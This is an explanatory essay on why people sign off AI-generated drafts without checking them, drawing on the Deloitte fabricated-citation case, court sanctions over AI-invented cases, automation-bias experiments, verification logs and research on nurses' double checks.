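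Deloitte's best-known AI failure began when its staff used AI to format references. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the system behind its welfare compliance rules. The department agreed to let Deloitte use an AI tool to analyse the system's code. Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance that, at the end of the project, its staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Researchers have also ended up with false references after asking a chatbot to tidy a bibliography.

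The report, dated July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five different pages. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the fake sources, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported them on 22 August. Deloitte told the department that day that the problems were limited to footnotes and references, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. This was wrong, because the report also contained invented quotations attributed to a federal judge, which were removed in the revised version, according to Fortune (2025).

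Deloitte gave two different accounts of its review. In its September letter to the Department of Finance, the firm wrote that it had trained the whole team on the importance of reviewing AI output against source materials, and that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but not all. In October, chief executive Joanne Gorton apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte's *Apology* (2025)).

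The first account describes a check that missed some errors, and the second suggests that staff skipped the required check. Both could be true if someone looked over the references without opening the sources. The nonexistent books make this likely, since anyone who searched a library catalogue for them would have found nothing. If that is what happened, more training in how to review would not have helped much, because the staff had already been told what to do.

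Deloitte also admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. In *Urgent response requested*, Rishniw (2025) asked the firm on the department's behalf to repay A$97,587.11, citing this admission and the report's errors. According to CFO Dive, the department later confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000 on a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The refund was roughly 22% of the price.

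Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a new review, which produced a corrected report in late September. According to HRD, officials said Deloitte had done this review without AI. The firm maintained that the changes did not affect its findings. Rudge was unconvinced because the corrected report replaced single fake references with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence.

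Butler Snow had made a similar defence in Alabama, arguing that real cases supported the points in its motions. The judge gave the firm no credit for this, calling it "a stroke of pure luck". Her reasoning seems to apply to consultants too, since a source found afterwards may show that a claim is true but not that they had grounds for making it.

### What Deloitte's clients changed

AGS's *Legal update no. 327* says the Australian government published model contract clauses on AI in March 2025. That was about three months after it hired Deloitte and four months before the faulty report. The government has since revised its standard documents for hiring consultants. The Department of Finance told suppliers that government buyers now state whether they consent to AI use. If they consent, they receive details of the planned use, and the supplier must use only approved AI systems, carry out "quality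 assurance checks" on the output and keep detailed records of how it used AI. Oberon Review reported that the government also planned clauses making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

Under these terms, Deloitte would clearly have breached its contract by formatting the citations with tools its client had not approved. The terms are weaker on review, since the department's summary does not specify what suppliers should compare the output with, and the records cover the use of AI but not the checking. Deloitte could have argued that the review it described in September met the quality assurance requirement, even though it caught only some of the errors.

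It is less clear what Deloitte changed. Gorton promised "appropriate actions" under internal policies but did not announce a new review procedure. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing the firm's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Deloitte Canada admitted that AI use had led to fake citations in its C$1.6 million report on the health workforce of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province. The province changed its contract template ten days after the fake citations became public, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*.

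### Code review leaves a better record

Software companies required human sign-off long before AI could write code. Typically, a programmer proposes a change, and it joins the shared code only after a colleague reads it, comments, and approves it. The system logs who approved the change, when, and what they wrote. A company can therefore see which approvals came within minutes and without a comment, which a law firm usually can't do for its briefs.

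Like the edit records for clinical notes, the log doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed a change. A quick approval without comment may be reasonable when the change corrects a spelling, but reckless when it adds 1,000 lines.

To find out whether sign-off catches errors, a company has to link approvals to later faults, and even then the result can mislead. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 AI-written changes, 400 of them quickly and without comment. Later, 8 of those 400 and 12 of the other 600 cause a fault, so the rate is 2% in both groups. Slow review may have achieved nothing. But if reviewers spent longer on riskier changes, it may have prevented many faults. To tell which is true, the company would have to compare changes of similar size and risk.

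### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon was tightening its code review after outages on its shopping site. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly wrote in an internal email that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false". It said only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

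Other reports based on internal documents suggest that Amazon was more worried than this. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites both reports. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers working on 335 critical systems had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them.

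The reset and the denial may both be accurate, because Amazon could require two reviews for all changes to critical systems without having a rule about engineers who use AI. The senior sign-off is harder to reconcile with the denial. Amazon may have considered and dropped it, but the public evidence doesn't show that it ever took effect.

Amazon confirms that it added human review after an earlier incident, in which its cloud cost-tracking service was interrupted in one region in December 2025. The *Financial Times* blamed AI, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause the same problem with any tool. Its new safeguards still included mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

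In the one retail incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Senior approval of AI-written code might not have prevented this, because the AI gave advice, not code. Checking the advice against the wiki might not have helped either, since the wiki was also wrong. The engineer would have needed to compare the advice with the current system or ask someone who knew that system. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, and that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

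### Why public failures don't give a failure rate

Suppose one firm's reviewers catch 99 of 100 bad drafts, while another firm's reviewers miss the only bad draft they get. Each firm has one public failure, and outsiders can't tell which firm's review works better because the 99 catches stay private.

Most public cases also involve documents with critical readers. Opposing lawyers read a motion, and Deloitte's report was public and covered a subject that Rudge knew well. An internal memo or a private letter of advice may have no such reader, so its errors can go unnoticed for years.

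Surveys could fill some of this gap, but the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how. The British government research that the ICO cites asked employers about their own conduct. Employees could say more about whether a policy exists, whether they know what it requires and whether they have broken it.

Even good answers to those questions could be misleading. At Sullivan & Cromwell, nearly all lawyers with authorised access to AI tools should know the policy, because they must complete the training to get access. At Butler Snow, Reeves could have said in a survey that he knew the AI policy and had broken it. Cranford could have said, apparently truthfully, that he had never used a public chatbot to find cases for a court. A survey would identify him only if it included a question about signing off a colleague's citations without opening the sources.

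## Why do people sign off AI work they have not checked?

People who sign off AI work without checking it are often acting in their own interest. Most drafts are fine, many errors never come to light, and checking takes time the reviewer would rather spend on something else. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the problem, because people also follow wrong AI answers when they have good reason to be careful. Employers can make both problems worse by how they organise the work.

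### What a check is worth to the reviewer

A simple model shows when a purely self-interested reviewer would check a draft. Let p be the chance that the draft contains a serious error, and d the chance that a check finds it. Let s be the chance that somebody exposes an error left in the released work, and L what the reviewer loses if that happens. Let c be the burden of checking.

A reviewer who skips the check expects to lose p × s × L. Checking removes a share d of that loss but costs c, so it pays only if

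p × d × s × L > c

We can measure L and c in hours of the reviewer's time. Suppose that 3% of drafts contain a serious error, a check always finds it, and somebody exposes one in five of the errors that get out. Exposure is as bad for the reviewer as losing 100 hours (L), and a check takes half an hour (c). Checking then saves the reviewer an expected 0.03 × 1 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.6 hours, which is more than the 0.5 hours it takes, so the reviewer checks. If a better AI tool cuts the error rate to 1%, the expected saving falls to 0.2 hours and the reviewer stops checking.

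Over 1,000 drafts, the old tool produces 30 bad ones and the reviewer catches them all. The new tool produces only 10, but the reviewer no longer checks, so all 10 get through. Improving the AI has therefore increased the number of errors that reach readers. Further improvements would reduce that number again. The worst tool in this example has an error rate just under 2.5%, which is barely low enough for the reviewer to stop checking.

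Real reviewers have to guess p from experience, and those who rarely open a source will rarely find an error. They could then stop checking well before the tool is reliable enough for skipping checks to serve even their own interests.

Reviewers who doubt their own ability also have less reason to check. With the old tool, a reviewer who expects to find only 70% of errors gets 0.42 hours of benefit for 0.5 hours of work. Using AI might reduce that ability over time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the patients before and after also differed, so this is weak evidence of lost skill. Nobody has shown the same effect in people who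 review drafts.

A certificate changes this calculation only if it raises s or L. With the better tool, the reviewer would start checking again if the loss from exposure rose above 250 hours or the chance of exposure rose above 50%. A tick-box that nobody looks at raises neither, but a threat of perjury charges might raise the loss that far.

The model leaves out honesty. Some people will check a draft because they don't want to sign a false statement, whether or not anyone would find out. Honesty probably matters, but many ICML reviewers still broke the ban on AI.

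It also leaves out other people's losses, except as far as the reviewer cares about them. If an AI scribe omits a symptom, the patient may suffer without anyone tracing the harm to the note. In that case s is close to zero, and even a very large penalty gives a selfish doctor little reason to check.

### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, that tested how readily people accept AI answers. The experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

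Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

That figure is easy to misread, because people who consult a chatbot may be the ones who are stuck. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. Participants without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

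Shaw and Nave report an effect size, Cohen's h, of 0.81 for this experiment and 0.82 for all three. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But they compared right advice with wrong advice, so their figure includes both the benefit of good answers and the harm of bad ones. Comparing wrong advice with no AI gives an h of about 0.29, which is fairly small.

Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. This is a problem for review rules because a reviewer who already feels sure has no obvious reason to open a source.

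People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Similarly, a survey of 319 knowledge workers, which Margondai and colleagues cite, found that people who were more confident in the AI they used in their real jobs reported less critical thinking when they used it. The survey can't show that confidence was the cause, because people may sensibly think less about tasks that AI does well.

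Other experiments found that AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model that was usually wrong on these questions. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 3% and 9%.

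A reviewer who can't find a citation should say they couldn't confirm it, which Steven Schwartz failed to do with "Varghese".

Participants in these experiments weren't asked to review a draft, and they had only their own reasoning to check the AI's answer. A lawyer can check a citation much more easily by looking it up in a legal database. The results therefore don't show how many bad drafts a professional would approve, but they make it more plausible that a reviewer who reads an AI draft without looking up any sources will be more confident in it than they should be.

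### Rare errors in fluent text

People are also bad at spotting things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, some misses of this kind were hasty responses, which people corrected if they got the chance.

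If reviewing text works in the same way, better AI weakens review in two ways. It lowers p, which reduces the reason to check, and it may also lower d for those who still check. The comparison with images fits a reviewer who reads through a draft looking for anything odd much better than one who looks up each citation, because a search can reveal that a case doesn't exist, however rare nonexistent cases are.

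The study of dictated medical notes suggested that clumsy or garbled text is one of the few warnings a reader gets, so fluent writing makes reading through a draft even less useful. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "uncertainty laundering" for a related problem, in which an AI tool turns weakly supported material into a polished document that hides how weak the support was. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always presented its wrong answers confidently, so their experiments can't show how much the confident wording contributed.

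### Does accountability make people check?

Psychologists studied this question in aviation long before today's chatbots. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias than the others. In a thesis, Wilkins cites this result as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but says there is surprisingly little research on accountability and automation.

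Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not accountability had been imposed on them.

Lawyers and doctors who review AI drafts probably resemble the pilots more than the students. They already answer for their work, so one more signature may not make them feel more responsible. But the study of pilots found the link between feeling accountable and checking only in a later analysis. Being careful may lead pilots both to check more and to feel more responsible, in which case making people feel responsible would not make them check more.

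Newer experiments with language models have tested the effect of money instead. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of winning $20, and told them immediately whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those given payments and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without them. The payments and feedback also helped people on questions where they had no AI.

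| Share of correct answers | No AI | AI available but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% |

The participants clearly tried harder, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy compared with working alone. The drop was about 12 percentage points without the payments and feedback and about 19 with them. Each participant answered only one question without AI, so the difference between those two drops could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that the incentives made people less vulnerable to bad advice.

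The feedback may have mattered more than the money. It immediately showed participants that the chatbot could mislead them, which corrects a reviewer's guess about p. In the experiments with Step 3.5 Flash, The Next Web reports that paying people for accuracy raised it only from 9% to 16%, compared with 27% for people working without AI. The two studies used different questions and models, so this comparison is only weak evidence. If feedback does matter more, sanctions will be a poor substitute for it, because a lawyer may learn of a false citation months after filing it, or never.

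No published experiment appears to have tested whether signing a certificate makes people verify a language model's draft. A firm could test this fairly easily by requiring a random half of its reviewers to sign and recording how often people in each half opened the cited sources.

### When the workload leaves no time for it

The amount of work employers assign affects how much time people have for checking. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the *Financial Times* that people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection work to a tight schedule and "have many cases to review". The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises his comments.

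In the model, c depends on the reviewer's workload as well as the half hour the check takes. If the reviewer's day is already full, checking means staying late or missing a deadline, and the half hour might feel like an hour. Checking would then not be worthwhile even with the old, error-prone tool. Scroll addresses this directly by capping how much AI-assisted copy its editors review. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend something similar for critical decisions, a minimum "review budget" that protects time for checking.

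Giving reviewers more time may not be enough by itself to make them check AI output. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants who had 30 seconds per question were less accurate without AI than those with no limit (32.6% compared with 46.9%). But participants who consulted the chatbot were no more likely to follow its wrong answers with the limit (72.3%) than without it (74.6%). Participants with unlimited time had no reason to spend it questioning the chatbot's answers, and a reviewer with a lighter caseload might not either.

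### Approving is easier than refusing

A reviewer who finds an error often has to explain it, send the draft back and annoy whoever is waiting for it. Approving the same draft may take one click. If refusing costs r hours, the condition for checking becomes

p × d × (s × L − r) > c

With the old tool, s × L is 20 hours. If refusing a draft adds four hours of explanation and delay, the left side is 0.03 × (20 − 4) = 0.48 hours, just below the half hour that a check takes. The reviewer stops checking, partly because finding an error is now unwelcome, even though neither the tool nor the penalties have changed.

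Crootof and colleagues describe a severe version of this problem in American medicine. Many states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs before prescribing opioids. The company behind it insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Doctors therefore have a strong reason to agree with the software, even though the decision is formally theirs.

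The pressure on someone reviewing a brief or a report is usually much milder. It may still matter when the draft comes from a senior colleague, as it did for William Cranford at Butler Snow. Kasneci and Kasneci want software to make it easier to verify output than to accept it, for example by linking each claim to its source. An employer could also ask for a short reason with every decision, not just refusals. That would remove some of the imbalance, although people can paste in the same reason each time.

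### Rules written for outsiders

Some organisations may get most of what they want from a review rule just by having one, even if it does not work. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations in general adopt formal structures partly because outsiders regard them as proper, which earns the organisations legitimacy whether or not the structures improve the work. They also argued that when formal rules interfere with daily work, organisations keep the two separate and avoid looking too closely at how the work differs from the rules.

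In the 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can inspect. The same can happen with a rule that requires review of AI output, because approvals and training certificates are easy to produce and count.

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many human reviewers now play a "stand-in" role, in which their presence serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. The notices of editorial review at Ventures Media may be the clearest example among newsrooms.

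This theory is easy to apply too widely, because an ignored rule might be sincere but badly carried out, as Butler Snow's AI policy seems to have been. A better sign that a rule exists for show is that managers never look at evidence they could easily collect, such as whether ten approved drafts cite real sources.

### Does the reviewer just take the blame?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them. As a result, the policies can do harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

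A government agency that would hesitate to let software make decisions alone may go ahead if a human has to approve the results. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the agency's case before it could start using the algorithm.

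Part of this argument also applies to AI drafts. A firm that tells its clients a person checks everything can adopt a drafting tool sooner, and use it more widely, than it otherwise could given the tool's error rate. When a bad draft gets out, the person who signed it is the easiest to punish. Crootof and colleagues discuss the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame without having had any real power over the outcome.

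But that term doesn't fit most of the lawyers who have been caught. Anyone with a legal database can find out whether a case exists, whereas an official who oversees a risk score may have no way of knowing whether it is right. Matthew Reeves also broke his own firm's rules. Green's complaint about blame seems fairer for a doctor whose employer imposes an AI scribe, deletes the recordings and leaves two minutes between patients, because that doctor is responsible for a note they have no good way of checking.

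Crootof and colleagues cite Green's survey but are more hopeful that the law can improve. They want rule-makers to say why the person is there, consider the setting, and regulate the whole system of people, software and employers. For example, a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one who is there only to explain a decision just needs to understand it.

American regulation already takes human limits into account in some industries. Federal railway rules tell the designers of automatic train controls to allow for operators' limited memory and attention. The operator must take an active part for at least 30 minutes at a time and get timely feedback on what the system is doing. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. Nuclear regulators have 563 pages of guidelines on control-room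 displays, and certain medical devices must pass tests with their intended users.

In these industries, mistakes can kill people and expert agencies supervise closely. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may not be worthwhile elsewhere. Courts, for example, are not going to regulate the layout of briefs in that much detail. Crootof and colleagues also describe the rules without measuring how many accidents the rules prevent. But other organisations could easily copy the requirement to write down assumptions. An organisation could state that it expects reviewers to catch 80% of serious errors in 20 minutes per draft, and then test whether they do.

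Like Crootof and colleagues, Green would accept human oversight if an agency could show that it worked. The main difference is that Green would start by making the organisation prove its case before using the system, while Crootof and colleagues would start by having regulators specify a better system. For drafted work, Green's demand for evidence seems more urgent, because hardly any organisation has measured what its reviewers catch.

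Better design can still change the reviewer's calculation in a way that a certificate can't, by making checks faster. Suppose the software shows the relevant passage from each source beside the sentence that relies on it, and this cuts a check from 30 minutes to 6. A check is worth 0.2 hours to the reviewer and now takes only 0.1, so checking becomes worthwhile again without any new penalty. The risk is that reviewers will take the mere presence of a source as proof and not read the passage. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "legitimacy laundering", when a document lends authority to a claim that it doesn't support.

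## Do verification logs and second reviewers make checking real?

A verification log makes it harder to say a check was done when it wasn't, and a second reviewer can catch errors the first missed. Both depend on details that organisations often get wrong. No published trial appears to have tested either on language model text, so the best evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses have double-checked each other's work for decades.

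### What goes in a log

A verification log records each item someone checked, the source they checked it against, and when they checked it. It needs a row for each claim rather than each source, because AI output can cite a real case but attach a false quotation to it.

The table shows three rows that a careful reviewer might have written for Mike Singh Sethi's immigration brief, which cited the nonexistent "Eduardo v. Garland". The second row covers the real case that Sethi later wanted to cite instead. The checker, the times and the whole third row are invented.

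| Claim in the draft | Source opened | Passage that supports it | Checker and time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eduardo v. Garland" says reports on a country can corroborate an asylum seeker's fear | Westlaw, searched by name and by citation number | None; no such case | A. Reyes, 10:05–10:11 | Citation removed |
| *Udo v. Garland* says the same | Full opinion on Westlaw | None; it mentions such reports once, to distinguish an earlier case | A. Reyes, 10:12–10:31 | Citation rejected; another case needed |
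| The applicant went to the police the day after the attack | Hearing transcript, page 61 | "I went to the police the next morning" | A. Reyes, 10:32–10:36 | Supported |

Most of a verification log's value comes from the passage column. In the New York shipping case that The Volokh Conspiracy described, lead counsel had looked up the cited cases in LexisNexis, so counsel could have filled in the source column honestly. Filling in the passage column would have required finding each quotation in the opinion, and counsel would have had nothing to enter for the false ones.

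Each row of a verification log has to give a source that another person can open, with a page number where possible. "Checked online" isn't enough, and neither is an AI research tool's summary of a case. Each row also needs one named checker. Butler Snow's motions carried three lawyers' names, but two of them assumed that the third had checked the citations he added. "Could not confirm" must also be an acceptable outcome, so that a checker who finds nothing can record something other than a pass.

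The ICO recommends that organisations keep a related record for automated decisions, logging when and why a reviewer overrides the AI and what the reviewer considered in reaching a final decision. For drafted work, logging what the reviewer considered matters more, because a list of overrides shows that reviewers sometimes disagree with the AI but omits the approvals, where nominal review happens.

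### What makes a log costly to fake

Suppose a brief makes 40 claims, and each takes three minutes to check and another minute to record. Completing the log honestly then takes 160 minutes, while signing a statement that the claims were checked takes a few seconds, whether or not anyone checked them.

Inventing all 40 rows by hand might take 40 minutes, so cheating still saves two hours. But each invented row is a specific claim that a colleague can disprove by opening the page. The statement "I have reviewed all citations" is much harder to disprove, because someone usually has to find an error in the brief first, and the signer can then say that they checked and missed it. A log can expose a skipped check even when the draft is correct.

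Chatbots have made verification records easier to fake, though. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, Judge Kearney (2026) describes how Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer in a Philadelphia trademark case, had a new law clerk help with a motion. Anderson told the clerk to "double confirm" the citations and accepted the clerk's assurance that this was done. The judge's staff found eight faulty citations. When Anderson asked about them, the clerk produced a spreadsheet explaining each citation, and at least two AI detectors labelled the explanations as entirely AI-generated. Detectors can be wrong, but if these were right, the explanations came from the same kind of tool that had caused the errors.

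A log is more convincing if it includes evidence that a chatbot can't easily supply, such as the legal database's search history or a saved copy of the page with the passage marked. Judge Wingate, for example, requires staff to attach a printout of every cited case.

Someone also has to read the log, even if only a few rows of it. If nobody does, reviewers will probably start to copy the "supporting passage" from the draft instead of the source, or fill in every row at the end of the day. The 95 conference papers with an identical AI disclosure show how easily people can start pasting a written statement. Some signs of careless logging are easy to spot, such as 40 rows with the same time, or months of logs without a failed claim. Neither proves cheating, because a reviewer may have taken notes on paper first, or the drafts may have been good.

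One court case gives some encouragement. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, decided in June 2026 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides had filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway had discussed the plaintiff's briefs with their author, Kathleen Wilson, and let her own signature go on them without checking the citations. After the judge found two invented cases in one brief, Ridgeway had every citation in the plaintiff's filings analyzed and gave the court a chart of the results. The chart showed misrepresentations of law in several other filings, including a fake quotation.

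Going through the briefs citation by citation revealed these errors, which discussing their substance had not. By then Ridgeway also faced sanctions and had far more reason to be careful, so the format alone can't explain the difference.

### Does it matter where people sign?

Changing how reviewers sign off would take less work than keeping a log. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. They argued that signing first made people think about ethics before they had a chance to cheat. In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people reported their earnings on a tax form. A third experiment used mileage reports from 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Like a review certificate, the tax form had signers declare that they had "carefully examined this return".

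Governments spent time and money applying the idea that people are more honest when they sign a form at the beginning rather than the end. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in six studies with 5,794 participants. The team included all five researchers from the original paper. Their closest repeat of its first tax experiment had 1,235 participants, about twelve times as many.

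The team also noticed in the insurance data that, before anyone signed, cars in the sign-at-the-bottom group had already been driven about 15,000 miles more, on average, than those in the other group. Random assignment should have made the two groups nearly identical. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

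The failed replication mainly compared two places to put a signature, so it doesn't show that signatures are useless. Kristal and colleagues explicitly make no claim about signing versus not signing. A later experiment, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested that comparison more directly. Its 21,506 British and American participants played an online game in which they could make more money by evading tax, and most of them first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

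The wording of a certificate may therefore matter, and an organisation could reasonably borrow from the oaths that worked. But these experiments tested whether people lie for money. A better oath would do little for reviewers who skim a draft and sincerely believe they have checked it, because they aren't tempted to lie. An empty passage column would at least show them what they had not done.

### The arithmetic of four eyes

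If the two people in a four-eyes review work independently and each finds 60% of the errors, the first misses 40% and the second misses 40% of those. Together they miss 16% of the errors and find 84%.

The same reasoning produces some very optimistic figures. In 2005, the Canadian branch of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) calculated that independent double checks would cut a 5% error rate to 1 in 400 (5% of 5%), according to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on preventing medical errors.

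A second reviewer's value depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses they catch. The second reviewer may look less carefully if they know a colleague has approved the draft, and the first may relax because someone else will look afterwards. The figures below are invented.

| How the reviewers work | First finds | Second finds, of the errors the first missed | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 60% | 84% |
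| Second sees the approval and checks less | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| Second relies on the approval completely | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Each relies partly on the other | 40% | 20% | 52% |

In the last row, two reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer working alone, and the organisation pays for both.

Even reviewers who never speak to each other can together catch fewer than 84% of errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are invented cases, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and half are misdescribed real cases, which each catches 30% of the time. Each reviewer still finds 60% overall, but together they find 99% of the invented cases and only 51% of the misdescribed ones, or 75% in total. The most useful second reviewer is someone who is good at finding what the first tends to miss.

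Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) argues that "correlated failures don't multiply." In its example, a nurse who confirms a colleague's choice of vial works the same shift, has the same workload and looks at the same vial. Two people who review the same fluent AI draft under the same deadline are in a similar position.

### Local counsel as second reviewers

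American courts already have a kind of second-reviewer rule. A lawyer from another state often needs a local lawyer to sponsor them, and both may sign the filings, but the second signature has often added no further check.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. One of them, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and none on him, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

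Jeffrey Goldin, the local lawyer in the Philadelphia case, had not read the cited cases either and, in Kearney's words, "simply signed his name". Mark McClinton, one of the Mississippi lawyers, even let his co-counsel add his signature to filings he had not read. More signatures don't necessarily help, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one company had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority.

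Trust seems to be a common reason for skipping the second check. Kearney cites a case in which a firm normally checked sections written by other firms but made an exception because of its "close relationship" with the drafter. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and the firm that signed $10,000.

Courts disagree about how to treat the second signer. The Philadelphia judge also spared local counsel a fine, while the Mississippi judge fined both local lawyers $1,000 and removed them from the case. Leniency encourages people to admit mistakes, which helps courts find out what happened. But it also gives local lawyers less reason to refuse a brief that arrives too late to check, and the second review is worth having only if they refuse such briefs. These cases are all failures, because a local lawyer who removes a false citation before filing doesn't appear in a court's opinion.

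Goldin has since made an agreement that gives the second reviewer time and sources to check filings. Anderson's firm must send him future filings at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of every authority they cite, and he will arrange a fuller review and certify it. This takes up much of the drafting time when deadlines are short. Anderson had only three business days to write the motion that caused the trouble.

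### What nurses' double checks show

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records to find errors.

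Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1.0%). For another 3,296 (92.5%), the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as their own answer. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none. A hospital that counted signatures would have found high compliance, because a signature doesn't show whether a check was independent.

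The required double checks were not significantly associated with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the results were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

Defenders of double-checking can reply that the study hardly tested the method they recommend. According to Patient Safety Solutions, ISMP says that two professionals should assess the question separately and compare conclusions only after both have finished. Westbrook and colleagues had only 36 such independent checks, too few to show much about the method. Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* reports that pharmacists were advised to keep following the existing recommendations on independent checks until there was more evidence.

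The study's results were more hopeful for voluntary checks. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. People may check more thoroughly when they have decided that a check is worthwhile. Or careful nurses may ask for more checks, in which case the checks explain less of the difference.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (AHRQ PSNet, 2018) found that pairs of nurses in a simulated setting caught more errors than nurses working alone, which supports the defenders of second reviewers. A literature review from NursingCenter (2019) suggests that the advantage depends on the type of error. Double checks were better at catching a wrong vial, but the improvement was not statistically significant for dosing errors that required a calculation from the patient's weight.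 If the same holds for AI drafts, a second reader may help more with an invented case than with a subtle misreading of a real one.

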